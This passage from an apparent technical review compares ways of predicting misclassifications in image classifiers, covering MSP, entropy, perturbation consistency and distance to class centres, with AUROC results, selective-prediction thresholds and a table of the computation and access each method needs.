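With a margin of 2, for instance, the logit vector has to move by at least 1.41 to change the predicted class. Since the output already contains the margin, consistency can help only if the logits of wrong predictions move differently from those of correct predictions with the same output. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

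This agrees with their broader results, which cover 201 evaluations with three seeds per configuration. On unaltered images, consistency predicted misclassification less accurately than MSP in every model family. For frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073. Consistency added information on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where MSP was overconfident. But a combination of the two measures learned under noise did not help with kinds of shift absent from its training.

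Gogulapati tested the added value of hidden representations directly, using a ResNet-18 that misclassified 708 of the CIFAR-10 test images. The internal score was the distance from the last hidden representation to the centre of the predicted class. Gogulapati combined the scores using logistic regression.

| Error predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.9235 |
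| Distance | 0.8224 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.8814 |

Adding distance lowered the AUROC by 4.2 points. A combined score could ignore distance, so the drop comes from how the regression used it. A likely cause is scale, because most predictions have an MSP close to 1, where large differences in risk correspond to tiny differences in MSP and entropy. If entropy has a standard deviation of 0.3, a fall in MSP from 0.9999 to 0.99 changes the entropy term of the fitted score by about 0.3, while an increase of one standard deviation in distance adds 0.59 to the score. Distance would then determine much of the order among confident predictions, which MSP had ranked well.

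Using $\ln(1-\text{MSP})$ as the input would avoid this, since it equals −9.2 in the first case and −4.6 in the second. The regression's training data also contained only 76 errors. The experiment is good evidence against adding a raw distance to a small regression, but it does not show whether the distance contains extra information about errors. It used one network, one seed and no shifted images.

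The weaker ranking meant that fewer predictions could be accepted. Gogulapati chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. With 1,000 calibration images, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-part score 80.6%. With 250, no threshold on either score that used distance met the guarantee. Under the study's rules, a threshold has to accept at least 171 of the 250 images if none of the accepted predictions is wrong, and at least 220 if one is. A few errors among the most confident predictions can therefore leave no threshold that qualifies.

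A stronger test would train the baseline on all the logits and the predicted class. A useful control shuffles the internal score among predictions with the same class and a similar maximum softmax probability (MSP). If the shuffled score helps as much as the real one, the gain does not come from information about individual errors.

### Cost and access

Even a real improvement has to be large enough to justify the computing resources it requires. The estimates below are for a network like Gogulapati's, with ten classes, 512 units in the last hidden layer and 50,000 training images.

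| Measure | What it needs in advance | Extra work for each input | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP or normalised logits | At most a few hundred labels | Almost none | Output probabilities |
| Distance to class centres | 20 kilobytes of centres | Ten distances | One hidden layer |
| Nearest neighbours | 102 megabytes of features per layer | A search through the stored images | Hidden layers and training data |
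| Internal classifiers | About 5,000 trained weights for a head on the last layer | One small calculation per head | Hidden layers |
| Gradient of one logit margin | Nothing | One backward pass | The network's weights |
| Full Jacobian of the logits | Nothing | Ten backward passes | The network's weights |
| Perturbation consistency | Nothing | 8 to 15 times the computation, in Kalita and Singh's tests | Outputs for altered inputs |

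A backward pass, which computes derivatives, typically takes about twice as long as an ordinary run of the network. Computing the full Jacobian requires one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet.

Nearest-neighbour methods need a lot of storage for the early layers of a convolutional network. The first layer of this ResNet-18 produces 65,536 values per image, so storing them for the whole training set would take 13 gigabytes. Methods that search every layer therefore usually need to compress the activations first. The stored features, class centres and internal classifiers also have to be recomputed whenever the network is retrained.

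Internal classifiers are small compared with the network, which has 11 million weights. But they need more labelled data, particularly if a second model has to learn which of their patterns precede errors.

Someone who uses a model through an online service that returns only probabilities cannot compute most internal measures. Cattelan and Silva's method still works, because the logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant, and subtracting the average logarithm removes that constant. The service must return the probabilities of all the classes, with enough digits to tell very confident predictions apart.

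For an organisation that runs its own models, the extra computation can be modest. In ASTRANet, running all six networks and scoring the result takes less than 200 milliseconds per spectrum on one graphics processor. The anomaly scores take less than 50 milliseconds of processor time, so the ensemble accounts for most of the total.
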